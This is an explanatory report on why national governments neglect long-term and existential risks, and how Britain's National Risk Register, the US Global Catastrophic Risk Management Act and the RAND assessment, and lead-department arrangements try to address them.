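# How national governments organise to handle existential and long-term risks

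## Why ordinary government neglects long-term risks

National governments routinely plan for floods, power cuts and terrorist attacks. They find it harder to plan for dangers that may take decades to arrive, that belong to no single ministry, or that could end a society. Ordinary government tends to neglect these dangers even when ministers and officials know about them, so some countries have built special institutions to deal with them, including official risk assessments, parliamentary committees for the future and independent commissioners.

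The United Kingdom before 2020 is a well-documented example. From 2005 until just before Covid-19, officials ranked pandemic influenza as the country's most significant civil emergency risk. When Matt Hancock became health secretary in July 2018, his first-day briefing put the chance of a pandemic at 3% in any year, and the deaths in a "reasonable worst case" (the worst plausible form of a risk, which planners use as their benchmark) at 750,000. A pandemic came less than two years later, but it was caused by a coronavirus, and officials had planned for influenza. By June 2023 the official count of UK deaths involving Covid-19 had passed 225,000. Hallett (2024), who chairs the public inquiry, concluded in its first report, *Module 1*, that the country had been ill prepared for catastrophic emergencies in general and for the coronavirus pandemic in particular. The government's only pandemic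 strategy dated from 2011, and ministers and officials virtually abandoned it as soon as they had to respond to Covid-19.

The 3% figure partly explains how this could happen. Hancock held his post for just under three years. A 3% annual chance comes to about 9% over three years and about 60% over thirty. A minister who neglected pandemics would therefore probably leave office before one struck, even though a country that neglected them for a generation would probably be hit.

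### Kinds of risk

A long-term risk is one whose main harm may come after the present government has left office. It can be acute, meaning a sudden event that needs an emergency response, such as an earthquake, or chronic, meaning that it builds up slowly, as climate change does.

Other terms grade risks by severity. A global catastrophic risk, such as a supervolcanic eruption, threatens severe harm worldwide, whether or not humanity recovers. *Anticipatory Governance for Preventing and Mitigating Catastrophic and Existential Risks* (Boyd and Wilson, 2021) sets the threshold at the loss of a tenth of the human population or damage in the trillions of dollars. These two criteria are not equivalent: Covid-19 caused some 22 million excess deaths worldwide (about 0.3% of humanity), far below the first, but easily met the second. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent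 and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The clearest example is an engineered pathogen that killed everyone. Governments have learned most of what they know about emergencies from earlier ones, but they could not learn from an existential catastrophe in this way. Legal and academic definitions of all these terms vary.

### The parts of the state

Hancock was a minister, a politician whom the head of government appoints to run a ministry and can dismiss at will. His briefing came from Sir Christopher Wormald, the ministry's most senior official. Officials, or civil servants, are permanent and politically neutral, so Wormald, in post since 2016, would serve whichever minister came next. Their ministry, the Department of Health and Social Care, is a line ministry, which runs a particular field of policy, such as health, transport or defence. The centre of government is the group of offices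 that serve the head of government and the cabinet and coordinate the ministries. In Britain these are chiefly the prime minister's office at 10 Downing Street and the Cabinet Office.

Parliament makes the law, approves the budget and holds ministers to account. Much of its detailed work happens in committees, small groups of members who examine bills, question ministers and hear outside experts. Committees commonly follow the same divisions as the ministries, so a question that spans several ministries doesn't clearly belong to any one committee either. Finland's committee for the future is a deliberate exception.

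In a parliamentary system, such as Britain's, Finland's or New Zealand's, voters elect the parliament, and the government needs parliament's support to stay in office. A government with a disciplined majority can pass nearly any law, and its successor can repeal that law just as easily. In a presidential system, such as the American one, voters choose the president and the legislature separately, and neither can ordinarily remove the other over a disagreement about policy. A bill has to get through both houses of Congress and past the president, so action is harder to start than in a parliamentary system and often harder to undo. The president also replaces the top layers of officials on taking office.

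### Four causes of neglect

Most democracies hold national elections every three to five years. Preparing for a pandemic costs money now, and any benefit may go to an opponent. *Governing for the Future* (Boston, 2014) describes a strong incentive to favour whatever brings benefits before the next vote, and borrows Al Gore's phrase that "the future whispers while the present shouts". The economist William Nordhaus formalised the idea in his work on political business cycles. He argued that if voters judge a government only on its past performance, even a perfect democracy will make decisions "biased against future generations". *The Politics of When* (Jacobs, 2008) takes that claim as the starting point of the electoral theory.

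People not yet born cannot vote, so longer terms of office would not help them. Yoshihiko Noda, then Japan's prime minister, complained to the United Nations in 2012 that representatives who serve the living give no guarantee to future generations. Standard economic appraisal can make this bias toward the living worse. At a discount rate of 4% a year, damage of $1 million a century from now is valued at about $20,000 today, and Boyd and Wilson object that such tools hide the true value of prevention. But the fact that future generations cannot vote does not explain why governments neglect catastrophes that could plausibly strike within present voters' lifetimes, since those voters have enough selfish reasons to want protection.

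Part of that explanation is how governments divide their work. In Hallett's example, the health department decides that the best defence against a pandemic is permanent screening facilities at ports and airports. The Home Office is responsible for borders, so it would have to build them. The foreign and trade departments might reasonably object, the Treasury might worry if the plan also meant supporting businesses and workers, and the health department has no authority to settle these disputes. Emma Reed, an official whose remit included pandemic preparedness, told the inquiry that nobody had discussed quarantine or contact tracing with her. Boyd and Wilson add that ministries are busy with daily operations and that each thinks its own risks are important, so none is well placed to rank them all. They also find that for many threats that cut across ministries, no person or organisation is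 accountable.

The fourth cause is that successful prevention is hard for voters to see. When a levee holds, the news doesn't cover it, and voters would have to imagine the flood it prevented to give a politician credit. After a few years without floods, the budget for levees starts to look like waste.

It is much harder to say how much each of these causes contributes. In its *Longtermist institutional reform report*, Founders Pledge, which advises charitable donors, sorts the causes of short-termism into failings of knowledge, motive and institutions, but is uncertain how strongly any of them operates. There are at least figures on the rewards for prevention.

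### What American voters reward

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, studied American counties, of which there are 3,141, across the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. For each county and election they brought together the vote share of the president's party, federal spending on disaster relief, federal spending on preparedness (flood control, for example, or planning for hurricanes) and the damage from natural disasters, with spending and damage covering the three years before the vote. In its basic form their model was:

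Vote = a + county effect + year effect + b₁ × Damage + b₂ × Relief + b₃ × Preparedness + b₄ × Previous vote + error

Damage and the two kinds of spending enter the model as logarithms of dollars per person. The county effect controls for lasting differences between counties, and the year effect controls for anything that affected the whole country in that election. The model therefore compares each county with itself across elections, to test whether the president's party did unusually well there when the county received unusually large sums.

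Raising disaster relief spending from $1 to $10 a head gained the US president's party about 0.77 percentage points of the vote in a county, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000 spent. The estimated effect of preparedness spending was close to zero and not statistically significant. Between 1985 and 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

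Yet preparedness spending saved more than it cost. In a separate regression of damage on earlier spending, a 1% rise in preparedness spending over two election cycles (about $6.7 million) was associated with a 0.105% fall in damage during the next cycle (about $49.4 million). That is $7.37 saved for every dollar spent, within a single four-year cycle. Projects such as levees keep protecting people after that, though they wear out. Assuming 4% interest and 6% depreciation a year, Healy and Malhotra estimate the full return at about $15 per dollar. This is an average over the projects the government funded, and they acknowledge that the next dollar would earn less if the government funded the most urgent projects first.

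Healy and Malhotra found that relief in the final year before an election had much the same effect on votes as relief over three years, so "myopic" in their title should not be taken to mean that voters notice only the last months before polling day. Voters ignored preparedness projects even when a single administration had both begun and finished them. They rewarded relief paid directly to individuals, but not relief spent on shared work such as clearing debris. Only 0.4% of preparedness spending was paid to individuals, too little to show whether voters would reward it if there were more. So the study lends less support to the electoral calendar as a cause of neglect than its reputation suggests. It fits better with the idea that prevention goes unrewarded because it rarely pays people directly. Healy and Malhotra also suggest that voters undervalue prevention because they cannot see the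 losses it averts, but they did not test this directly.

Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) argue in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* that this does not mean voters don't want prevention. In their 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults, 69% said that government should put prevention before relief, while 20% preferred the reverse. A follow-up in 2023, after Covid-19 had receded, gave similar results. They also asked respondents to judge a hypothetical governor seeking re-election. Raising spending on prevention, at the price of higher taxes and cuts elsewhere, gained the governor 3.3 times as much support as raising spending on relief.

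These samples were not random, and respondents were judging imaginary governors. To check how people actually vote, Gilens and colleagues looked for state ballot measures devoted to disaster preparedness between 1990 and 2022. They found eleven legislative referendums, of which voters approved 82%, compared with 75% of legislative referendums in general. With only eleven cases, that gap amounts to about one referendum, so the result shows little more than that voters are not put off by spending on prevention.

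The two studies are easier to reconcile than they appear, because survey respondents are told what the governor spent and voters in an election usually are not. Voters may well value prevention but not reward it because they never hear of it. Politicians may also do little to publicise it. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, a brief on research by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, reports that legislators typically believe the public cares more about help after a disaster. A legislator who believes this has little reason to advertise a flood wall. Short concludes in Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026) that officials should feel "emboldened" to spend more on prevention. But his evidence concerns storms, floods and disease, which voters have seen. They may be less supportive of guarding against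 something that has never happened.

### Democracies that paid early

The main objection to this diagnosis is that elected governments do sometimes impose heavy costs now for benefits decades away. Jacobs (2011), in *Governing for the Long Term*, draws this argument from the history of pensions in Britain, Canada, Germany and the United States. In 1977 the Carter administration and Congress raised contributions to Social Security, the federal pension scheme, in what was then the largest peacetime tax increase in American history. The increase cost over 0.4% of national income a year in its first four years, and forecasters expected it to sustain benefits without another rise until 2029. A 1983 reform under Reagan imposed tax rises and benefit cuts worth more than 0.5% of national income a year until 1989, and projections at the time showed the scheme solvent until 2060. Jacobs also treats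 Canada's 1998 pension reform as a commitment to investment.

In Britain, by contrast, Margaret Thatcher's government cut future pensions deeply in its 1986 reform, but the cuts to the earnings-related scheme took full effect only in 2010. Nobody had to give up much at the time, and later pensioners bore the loss.

These two results are surprising because one would expect the stronger government to take the longer view. Thatcher had a large, disciplined majority in one of the most centralised systems in the democratic world, whereas American decisions had to pass through both houses of Congress and the presidency. Jacobs explains the results through organised interests, which watch the distant future far more closely than the average voter does. These groups will accept a loss today to avoid a larger one later, but they would much rather shift the problem onto somebody else. They do so where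 institutions let them, but if each group can block the others, as in Washington, their remaining option is to accept the loss early.

Boston summarises the book's argument as three conditions that favour long-term investment: policymakers have some electoral safety, political elites broadly agree that the policy will bring long-term returns and is unlikely to fail, and well-organised groups find investing attractive enough, given their alternatives.

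Pensions meet the second condition unusually well, because the people who will retire in thirty years are already alive and actuaries can count them. There is no comparable basis for forecasting human extinction. Founders Pledge cites two estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe from artificial intelligence this century, one of 10% and another of between 0.1% and 1%, a difference of up to a hundredfold. The third condition looks even harder to meet, because the unborn cannot organise as employers and pensioners do. Jacobs's cases show that democracies can act for the long term, but not whether a democracy will do so for a danger that has no precedent and no lobby.

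### The jobs that any arrangement must do

Founders Pledge lists six things for governments to do about global catastrophes: foresee, understand, prevent, prepare, respond and recover. That is work on the danger itself. The causes of neglect call for a second list, of what has to happen inside the state for anyone to do that work and keep doing it:

1. Notice the danger, even if it has never happened and no ministry has a reason to look for it.
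2. Assess how likely and how harmful it is, in a form that lets ministers compare it with other risks.
3. Own it, which means naming a person or office with the authority to settle disputes between ministries and the duty to answer for inaction.
4. Fund prevention through the years in which nothing goes wrong.
5. Check, from outside the responsible ministry, that the owner has done the work.
6. Outlast an election, so that a new government inherits the work and has to give a reason for stopping it.

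## Assessing the risks and putting them on an official list

Governments usually identify and assess dangers through a national risk assessment, an official, regularly revised estimate of how likely the worst events facing the country are and how much harm they would do. Britain revises its list of risks often and explains its method in some detail, but it looks only two to five years ahead. In 2022 the United States passed a law requiring officials to assess threats to civilisation over the next thirty years.

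### How a risk gets onto the British list

The British government keeps a classified list of risks, the National Security Risk Assessment, and a public version, the National Risk Register. The latest register came out in July 2026 and has 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios, according to the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026).

UK officials first identify possible risks by consulting ministries, the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, scientists and emergency professionals, according to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026). They assign each risk they accept to a lead department, the ministry whose daily work is closest to it.

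Officials and experts then set aside the highly unlikely versions of the event and agree on a reasonable worst-case scenario. For river flooding, the 2026 scenario is a two-week flood in a large urban area that cuts off electricity and telecommunications for several weeks.

Next, according to evidence to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), the Cabinet Office sends the lead department a spreadsheet with guidance, and the department fills in the scenario's likelihood and impacts. For accidents and natural hazards, the department uses data, modelling and expert judgement to estimate the chance that the scenario will happen at least once in the next five years. For attacks, the window is two years because malicious threats change faster, and the estimate depends on what attackers intend, what they can do and how vulnerable their targets are. The percentage becomes a score: 1 for a chance below 0.2%,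 2 for 0.2% to 1%, 3 for 1% to 5%, 4 for 5% to 25%, and 5 for anything higher.

The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, written for the 2023 register, divides impact into seven kinds of harm: to human welfare, essential services, the economy, the environment, security, public behaviour and international relations. The department scores each from 0 to 5 and combines the seven scores into a single figure. The scores mainly cover harm inside the United Kingdom, even if the event happens abroad. Every score also has a confidence rating, shown on the published chart as a line extending from the risk's dot.

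Panels of experts, each with an independent chair, then review the results. The panels cover cyber attacks, natural hazards, economic damage and how people behave in a crisis, among other subjects. They look for gaps in the evidence and inconsistent scores. This check matters because each department scores its own risks and could avoid scrutiny by scoring them low.

The finished scores go into the classified assessment, and the Cabinet Office publishes as much of the assessment as it thinks safe. Officials used to compile the assessment in separate editions, but they now use a rolling process and reassess individual risks more often. The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2025* (2025) was the first register to draw on this process.

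The list is meant to be representative rather than complete, so that planners can prepare for the consequences that many emergencies share. A hospital without electricity needs a generator whether a storm or a hacker cut the supply, which is a good reason to leave out a rare kind of power cut. The reasoning is weaker for a disaster whose consequences resemble nothing else on the list, such as several years of failed harvests around the world.

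### What Covid-19 exposed

In her July 2024 report, Hallett traced Britain's poor preparation for Covid-19 partly to five flaws in its risk assessment. Officials relied too heavily on one scenario, influenza, and on how likely that scenario was. They planned to cope with the effects of a disease rather than to stop it spreading. They gave too little thought to how one emergency can set off another, and to long-term risks and their effect on vulnerable people. The assessment also had too little connection with the strategy and plans that should have followed from it.

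The first two flaws made each other worse. Planners who start from a scenario of 750,000 deaths look for hospital beds and mortuary space. They have little reason to buy tests or train contact tracers, which might prevent some of those deaths. Hallett recommended that the governments of the United Kingdom stop relying on single reasonable worst-case scenarios, assess a wider range, and also consider prevention, combinations of risks and long-term dangers.

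The government has since rewritten the pandemic scenario to cover all five routes by which a disease can spread. The 2026 register gives priority to an unknown pathogen, "disease X", that makes up to half the population ill, and puts its likelihood at 5% to 25% within five years. The 3% a year in Hancock's first-day briefing is about 14% over five years, within the same range. So officials still think a pandemic is about as likely as they did in 2018, but they now consider a wider range of diseases. The Cabinet Office reports that the government has also run its largest ever pandemic exercise. Lead departments now have to show how slow trends, such as climate change, affect the sudden risks they are responsible for.

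The change is smaller on Hallett's central point. The 2026 guidance still sets a reasonable worst-case scenario for each risk. Some risks, such as flooding, have several scenarios, but the 2023 register already allowed this.

### What a five-year window leaves out

Hallett's complaint about long-term risks has a simple arithmetical side. If a disaster has the same chance *p* of happening every year, its chance of happening at least once in *n* years is

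1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

A disaster with a 0.5% chance of happening each year, or about once in two centuries, has a chance of about 2.5% over five years and 14% over thirty. The table below compares it with Hancock's pandemic and two rarer events, whose rates come from *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), a study by the research organisation RAND for the American government.

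| Event | Chance per year | Within 5 years | British likelihood score | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic, as briefed in 2018 | 3% | 14% | 4 | 60% |
| Example disaster | 0.5% | 2.5% | 3 | 14% |
| Volcanic supereruption, anywhere on Earth | 0.0067% | 0.03% | 1 | 0.2% |
| Impact of a 300-metre asteroid | 0.001% | 0.005% | 1 | 0.03% |

If officials list only risks with at least a 5% chance of happening within the window, the example disaster would miss the list with a five-year window and easily make it with a thirty-year window, even though the danger is the same. The shorter window for attacks can also lower their scores. A 0.5% annual chance comes to just under 1% over two years, so an attack would score 2 where an equally likely accident would score 3.

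Britain's lowest likelihood band has no minimum, so a low probability does not by itself exclude a risk. But the government describes its risk register as covering events likely to happen within a few years, and hardly anything that could end a society is likely in that sense. Before Covid-19, the UK Government's *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies* covered events "reasonably likely to happen" within five years. When an MP asked how the register dealt with climate tipping points, Cabinet Office minister Jarvis (2025) replied in *Climate Change*, a written answer, that it focuses on sudden events "likely to occur over the next two-five years".

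When choosing scenarios, officials also leave out the highly unlikely versions of each event, so the list can rank a pandemic near the top but omit one that kills a third of humanity. The impact scale stops at 5, the score given to both a national power cut and disease X, so an event that nobody survives can score no higher than these.

One remedy is to rank risks by expected loss, the probability of an event multiplied by the harm it would do. If the example disaster would kill 200,000 people, its expected loss is 1,000 deaths a year. For a flood with a 20% annual chance of killing 50 people, the figure is 10. The flood gets the top likelihood score of 5 and the disaster only 3, yet the disaster's expected loss is a hundred times greater. For risks of this size, the comparison is useful because it gives governments a good reason to spend money preparing for events that probably won't happen.

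Ranking risks by expected deaths becomes unreliable when the harm is extinction. With eight billion people, a one-in-a-million annual chance of extinction comes to 8,000 expected deaths a year, well above the figure for the example disaster. A one-in-a-hundred-million chance comes to 80, well below it. Nobody can tell from experience which of those probabilities is closer to the truth, so extinction's place in the ranking depends on a guess.

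The answer also depends on whether future people count. Willis and colleagues cite an estimate that, on certain assumptions, perhaps 80 trillion people have yet to live. A one-in-a-billion chance of losing them would then equal an expected loss of 80,000 lives, and almost any speculative threat would outrank almost any present need. They quote the political scientist Joseph Nye's objection that this reasoning imposes a "dictatorship of future generations over the present one". But if future people count for nothing, the death of everyone is hardly worse than the death of 99 people in every 100, although humanity might recover from the second. An average also suits losses that a society can make good in later years, which is impossible after extinction.

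### A separate list for slow dangers

The 2020 register included chronic risks such as climate change and antibiotic resistance. Officials dropped chronic risks from the classified assessment in 2022, and the 2023 register also left them out. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, argued that this made it important to assess them promptly and thoroughly. The UK Government published its assessment, the *Chronic Risks Analysis*, in July 2025. It lists the analysis among the documents it has published since Hallett's report, but ministers had promised a process of this kind in 2023, before she reported.

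The analysis lists 26 chronic risks under seven themes, including biodiversity loss, an ageing population, reliance on global supply chains, and advanced AI, which Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, describes as a chronic risk. The Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science decided that probabilities would not work well for trends without a clear start or end date, so they used foresight, the organised study of several possible futures. For each risk, they reviewed the evidence, used workshops and existing scenarios to imagine how it might develop, and mapped which other risks it could worsen. The analysis also explains how readers can do the same by combining several risks into one scenario and following it from one year ahead to twenty or more.

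This adds the longer view that the register lacks, and it gives departments something to consult when they reassess a sudden risk. But the method produces no likelihood or impact scores, so a minister cannot use it to rank the 26 risks against each other or against a sudden risk such as a flood. Neither the method nor the list makes any department responsible for a chronic risk or provides money to reduce it. The measures it describes "may not represent current government policy". End-to-end encryption is on the list but has no assessment, because the government was still reviewing it. Ministers plan a new edition before the end of the current parliament.

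Even together, the two lists can miss sudden events that are very unlikely in the short term, which include most extinction-level events. The register covers sudden events in the next few years, and the analysis covers gradual trends. A supereruption, for example, is too sudden for the analysis and so improbable in any five-year period that it carries little weight in the register.

### The American law

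The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which Congress passed in December 2022, defines a global catastrophic risk as one that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale" (U.S. Code, 2022). It defines an existential risk as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction. The usual academic definition is broader and also includes a permanent collapse that leaves survivors, which American law would treat as catastrophic but not existential. The Act gives six examples of threats: severe pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes, sudden climate change and emerging technologies.

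The assessment is the job of the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which leads the federal response to disasters. They must work with senior designees from sixteen sets of offices, ranging from the president's national security adviser and the Joint Chiefs of Staff to NASA, the Treasury and the Geological Survey. Within a year, and every ten years after that, the Secretary must send Congress a report. It must estimate the total catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years, with likelihood and consequences given separately, list the possible threats, including very unlikely ones, and forecast whether the risk will rise or fall over the coming decade. Under these rules, the example disaster would be listed with a 14% chance of happening within 30 years, and the supereruption could not be left out for being too unlikely.

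The Act also requires officials to add an annex to each of the federal government's interagency emergency plans, with a strategy for meeting civilians' basic needs after a catastrophe. They must assume that essential infrastructure has failed at several levels, state and local governments are largely unable to function, and the armed forces can provide little help. FEMA must test the strategy in a national exercise within a year of adding the annex, and the Secretary must report to Congress within a year of the exercise.

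These deadlines are weak because the U.S. Code sets no date for the annex. The deadline for the exercise runs from the annex, and the deadline for the report runs from the exercise, so neither can start until officials write the annex. The Act also gives the Secretary no new powers, except to coordinate the assessments and reports.

### What the American assessment found

The Department of Homeland Security commissioned the first assessment from RAND. It came out around the end of October 2024, about ten months after the deadline, according to *Global Existential Risks* (Pielke, 2024). The assessment's findings do not necessarily represent the department's official view.

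Willis and colleagues searched research databases for unclassified work on the six hazards. For each hazard, they asked how it could cause a catastrophe, what the consequences would be, what could reduce them and how good the evidence is. They considered deaths, damage to ecosystems, breakdown of economies and governments, and loss of basic human capabilities. They looked beyond deaths because an event that killed relatively few people but brought civil society to a halt could still be a catastrophe.

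| Hazard | Likelihood | Quality of evidence | Next decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids and comets | City-sized devastation about every 100 years, country-sized every 100,000, global every 10 million | Geological record and astronomical observation | Steady or falling |
| Supervolcanoes | About one supereruption in 15,000 years | Clear that they occur; poor on when, where and global effects | Steady or falling |
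| Severe pandemics | Natural ones will become more frequent | Strong for natural outbreaks, weak for laboratory accidents and engineered pathogens | Rising |
| Climate change | 2°C of warming likely; less than 1% chance of more than 4°C | Robust for the near term, much weaker for tipping points | Rising |
| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century run from negligible to over 80% | Good for direct effects, weaker for indirect ones | Rising |
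| Artificial intelligence | Deeply uncertain | Little data and little rigorous modelling | Apparently rising, by an unknown amount |

They concluded that global catastrophic risk has grown in recent years and will probably keep growing. The table's most reliable frequency estimates are for asteroids and volcanoes, which are not getting more dangerous. The growing risks come from human activity, and the estimates for several of them are little better than guesses.

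The Act requires an estimate of cumulative risk over 30 years, but Willis and colleagues did not list one among their tasks. They gave likelihoods for individual hazards only where they thought this feasible. The law allows such omissions for individual threats but not for the cumulative estimate.

### What had happened by late 2026

The assessment came late and in a different form from the one Congress had ordered. The next is not due until December 2033, a long wait for risks that people can change in a few years. It is unclear whether FEMA has written the annex or held the exercise. Even an exercise would not settle the question for outsiders, because the results of national exercises are not made public, according to the legislative news service Legis1.

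FEMA has been poorly placed to take on extra work. More than 4,300 staff left in the 2025 fiscal year, from a workforce that averaged about 25,000, according to GAO's *FEMA Workforce* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors. In 2025 the agency withdrew its strategic plan and did not replace it. Between January 2025 and July 2026 four people ran FEMA in turn, none confirmed by the Senate. The auditors also found that FEMA had cut staff without assessing whether it could still meet its legal duties.

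The agency's future was also in doubt. Four days into his second term, President Trump called for the end of FEMA in its current form (Congressional Research Service, *The FEMA Act of 2025*, 2026). A bill in the House of Representatives would take FEMA out of Homeland Security, separating the two officials whom the 2022 Act put jointly in charge. The president's review council approved its final report in May 2026, and its main proposals concern disaster grants, flood insurance and where FEMA's staff should work (summarised in Congressional Research Service, 2026). These troubles suggest that a duty with no date, no new powers and no recent disaster behind it would be easy to postpone, though they don't prove that officials have dropped the annex.

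### Numbers or scenarios

Willis and colleagues had two main reasons for not centring their assessment on probabilities. For several of the hazards, the evidence is so thin that they would have little confidence in any estimate, even one from a formal survey of experts. The hazards also differ so much that a single scale would be more misleading than informative. Astronomers can count asteroids and calculate their orbits, but there is no comparable way to predict what leaders would decide in a nuclear crisis.

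They preferred storylines, which trace how an event could unfold and where someone could interrupt it. Their example is a severe solar storm, which can damage electricity grids. A government could shield the equipment, install controls that shut the grid down when a storm is forecast, stockpile the high-voltage transformers that take longest to replace, or store food for the weeks without power. An official can see from this that spare transformers would help, without first working out how often such storms occur. Britain does have an estimate. The National Audit Office reports that in 2025 the government put the chance of severe space weather within five years at 5% to 25%, which is a wide range but enough for a minister to see that the problem is not remote.

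The case against relying on scenarios is that they don't show a government how to divide its budget. A vivid scenario may also attract more money than a likely one. Officials who decline to estimate the probability of a danger still judge it implicitly when they decide how much to spend. Readers may also take a missing number as reassurance. Willis and colleagues warn against this, noting that low confidence in an estimate is not the same as a low probability.

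A single scenario can mislead as badly as a number, as influenza shows. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience*, which draws on a review of the British method, recommends using scenarios to explore uncertainty actively. That takes several scenarios, different enough to expose a plan that works only against the expected disease. It is probably sensible to use figures where there is a record to count from, as with asteroids and floods, and to give a range where experts disagree. For dangers with no record at all, officials can look for precautions that would help in most of the scenarios and cost little if none of them happens. Neither this approach nor an invented percentage can establish how much a government should spend in total.

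### How much to publish

Outsiders can challenge the assessment only if they can see it. Hospitals, companies and local councils also need to know what to prepare for. In his foreword to the 2023 register, the deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, wrote that the UK Government had left information out only for specific reasons, such as national security or commercial confidentiality. These reasons are real, since a full account of how to disable the water supply would help an attacker.

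The way officials protect secrets can distort the list. In 2023, officials grouped the most sensitive risks and plotted only each group's average score. A group with one impact score of 5 and three of 2 would appear at 2.75, so readers would not know that it included a catastrophic risk. The 2026 register leaves out some highly sensitive subjects. Anyone can read and dispute RAND's assessment, but it uses only unclassified work, so it takes no account of what intelligence agencies know about weapons programmes.

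Governments have little reason to keep their assessments of volcanoes and asteroids secret, because there is no enemy to inform. Engineered pathogens are much harder, because the evidence is poor enough to make outside criticism especially valuable, but publishing details could help somebody make one. Governments can let selected outsiders examine the method in private, as the Cabinet Office did in 2021 when it commissioned the Royal Academy of Engineering's *National Security Risk Assessment Methodology Review*. They can also publish the consequences of an attack without explaining how someone could carry it out. Hospitals can prepare if they know how many patients to expect and for how many weeks, even if they don't know how the pathogen would be made.

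## Deciding who in government is responsible

Britain gives every risk on its official list to a lead department. But no ministry can give orders to another, and the worst risks need several to act together. Governments have four main ways of assigning responsibility. They can leave each risk with one ministry, add a coordinating unit at the centre of government, send decisions to a committee of ministers with a matching group of senior officials, or put one minister or senior official in charge of all risks. Most countries combine these approaches. Britain has lead departments, a central unit and a ministerial committee, and in November 2026 a parliamentary inquiry called for a single minister as well.

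| Arrangement | Who can move money | Who can overrule a ministry | Main advantage | Usual sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead department | Its minister, within the ministry's own budget | Only the prime minister or cabinet | Experts, staff and legal powers are already in place | Other ministries assume the lead has everything in hand |
| Coordinating unit at the centre | Nobody in the unit, though its head can lobby the finance ministry | Nobody in the unit, unless the prime minister steps in | Its staff can look across all the ministries | Full meetings, after which no ministry changes its plans |
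| Committee of ministers, with senior officials | Its members from their own budgets, or the finance minister | The ministers together | Its decisions bind every ministry | It stops meeting |
| Single minister or officer | The holder, if the post has its own budget | The holder, with the prime minister's backing | One person has time for the work and answers for it | A grand title with no authority behind it |

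An engineered pandemic, caused by a pathogen that somebody designed and released on purpose, is a good test of all four. A government could try to make one less likely by requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to check orders for dangerous sequences. The rule would cost the companies money every year, and people would not notice if it prevented a pandemic.

### One ministry in the lead

In the UK, the Cabinet Office chooses the lead department for each risk. The Treasury makes policy on banks, for instance, so it also leads on any breakdown in financial services. Under the August 2023 version of the UK Government's *The Roles of Lead Government Departments, Devolved Administrations and Other Public Bodies*, the lead must watch for new dangers, assess them, try to prevent them, write and test plans, run the central response and organise the recovery. It must also work out which other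 ministries it needs and agree with them who does what. The lead can change partway through an emergency. In a flood, for example, the environment ministry runs the response and the housing ministry takes over for the recovery.

The best reasons for this model are legal and financial. Paddy McGuinness, deputy national security adviser from 2014 to 2018, gave the legal reason to the House of Lords National Resilience Committee on 9 July 2026 (*Uncorrected oral evidence*). Ministries hold the statutory powers and oversee the regulators and agencies in their fields, so a central body would have to take over all those powers or work through the ministries anyway. He added that a government that ran everything centrally might be able to handle only one emergency at a time.

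Baroness Neville-Jones, a former security minister, gave the financial reason for using lead departments. A ministry's money lies with its secretary of state, the cabinet minister who heads it and is accountable for it, and the British constitution makes that hard to change. She was critical of lead departments but told the committee that she had no better alternative. When she worked in the Cabinet Office, ministries would agree on a common line there, and then the lead department's minister would decide on something quite different, usually without regard to the other ministries' interests.

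An engineered pandemic would be hard to assign to a lead ministry from the first day. Under the 2023 allocation, which the government updated in November 2026, the health department leads on natural outbreaks and accidental laboratory leaks. The Home Office leads on the deliberate release of a pathogen, and the environment ministry leads on recovery from such a release in England. But in the first weeks of an outbreak, nobody may know whether the pathogen came from an animal, a laboratory or an attacker. If the right lead is unclear, the Cabinet Office advises the prime minister on which ministry to choose and coordinates the response until one is chosen.

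Prevention has no such fallback. The Home Office would be responsible for the risk of an attack and the health department would have to treat the patients, but the science ministry deals with the biotechnology industry and would hear its complaints. The Home Office could ask for the DNA rule but not impose it. If the science ministry refused, the proposal would probably go no further, and people outside government might never learn of it.

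### The Covid-19 Inquiry's case against the model

Hallett objected to using lead departments for what she called whole-system civil emergencies, which reach into nearly every part of government and society at once. A pandemic is one of these, as her example of screening at ports and airports showed. She did not object to lead departments for emergencies that one ministry can largely manage.

She recommended that the UK government abolish the lead-department model for whole-system emergencies. The Cabinet Office would lead the preparations instead. It would monitor how ready the other ministries were, help them to correct problems and take unresolved ones to ministers. Hallett also thought there were far too many committees and groups, so she proposed that each of the four governments in the United Kingdom keep just two core structures:

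- a single committee of ministers at cabinet level, which would meet regularly, include the health minister and have the head of the government or the deputy as its chair
- a single group of senior officials from across the ministries, which would carry out policy and report to that committee

The officials' group would review the remaining bodies within six months of its creation, aiming to reduce their number. Hallett also wanted an independent statutory body to check the work.

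The government accepted part of this in its January 2025 reply, which Civil Service World summarises in *Crisis response handbook update sets out more prominent role for Cabinet Office*. It agreed that the Cabinet Office should do more in whole-system emergencies, but "in addition to the lead government department model", which it kept even for catastrophic risks.

The remaining disagreement is mostly about who should lead preparations before an emergency. Hallett wanted the Cabinet Office to do it. Under the government's plan, as the Cabinet Office described it in July 2025, the Cabinet Office leads the response to a whole-system crisis but only supports the department responsible for the risk during planning. In a national power cut, for example, the energy department would work with the grid operator to restore supply, and every other department would deal with the effects on its own sector.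 The Cabinet Office would share out resources, arrange for ministers to make decisions, keep them informed and send out public messages.

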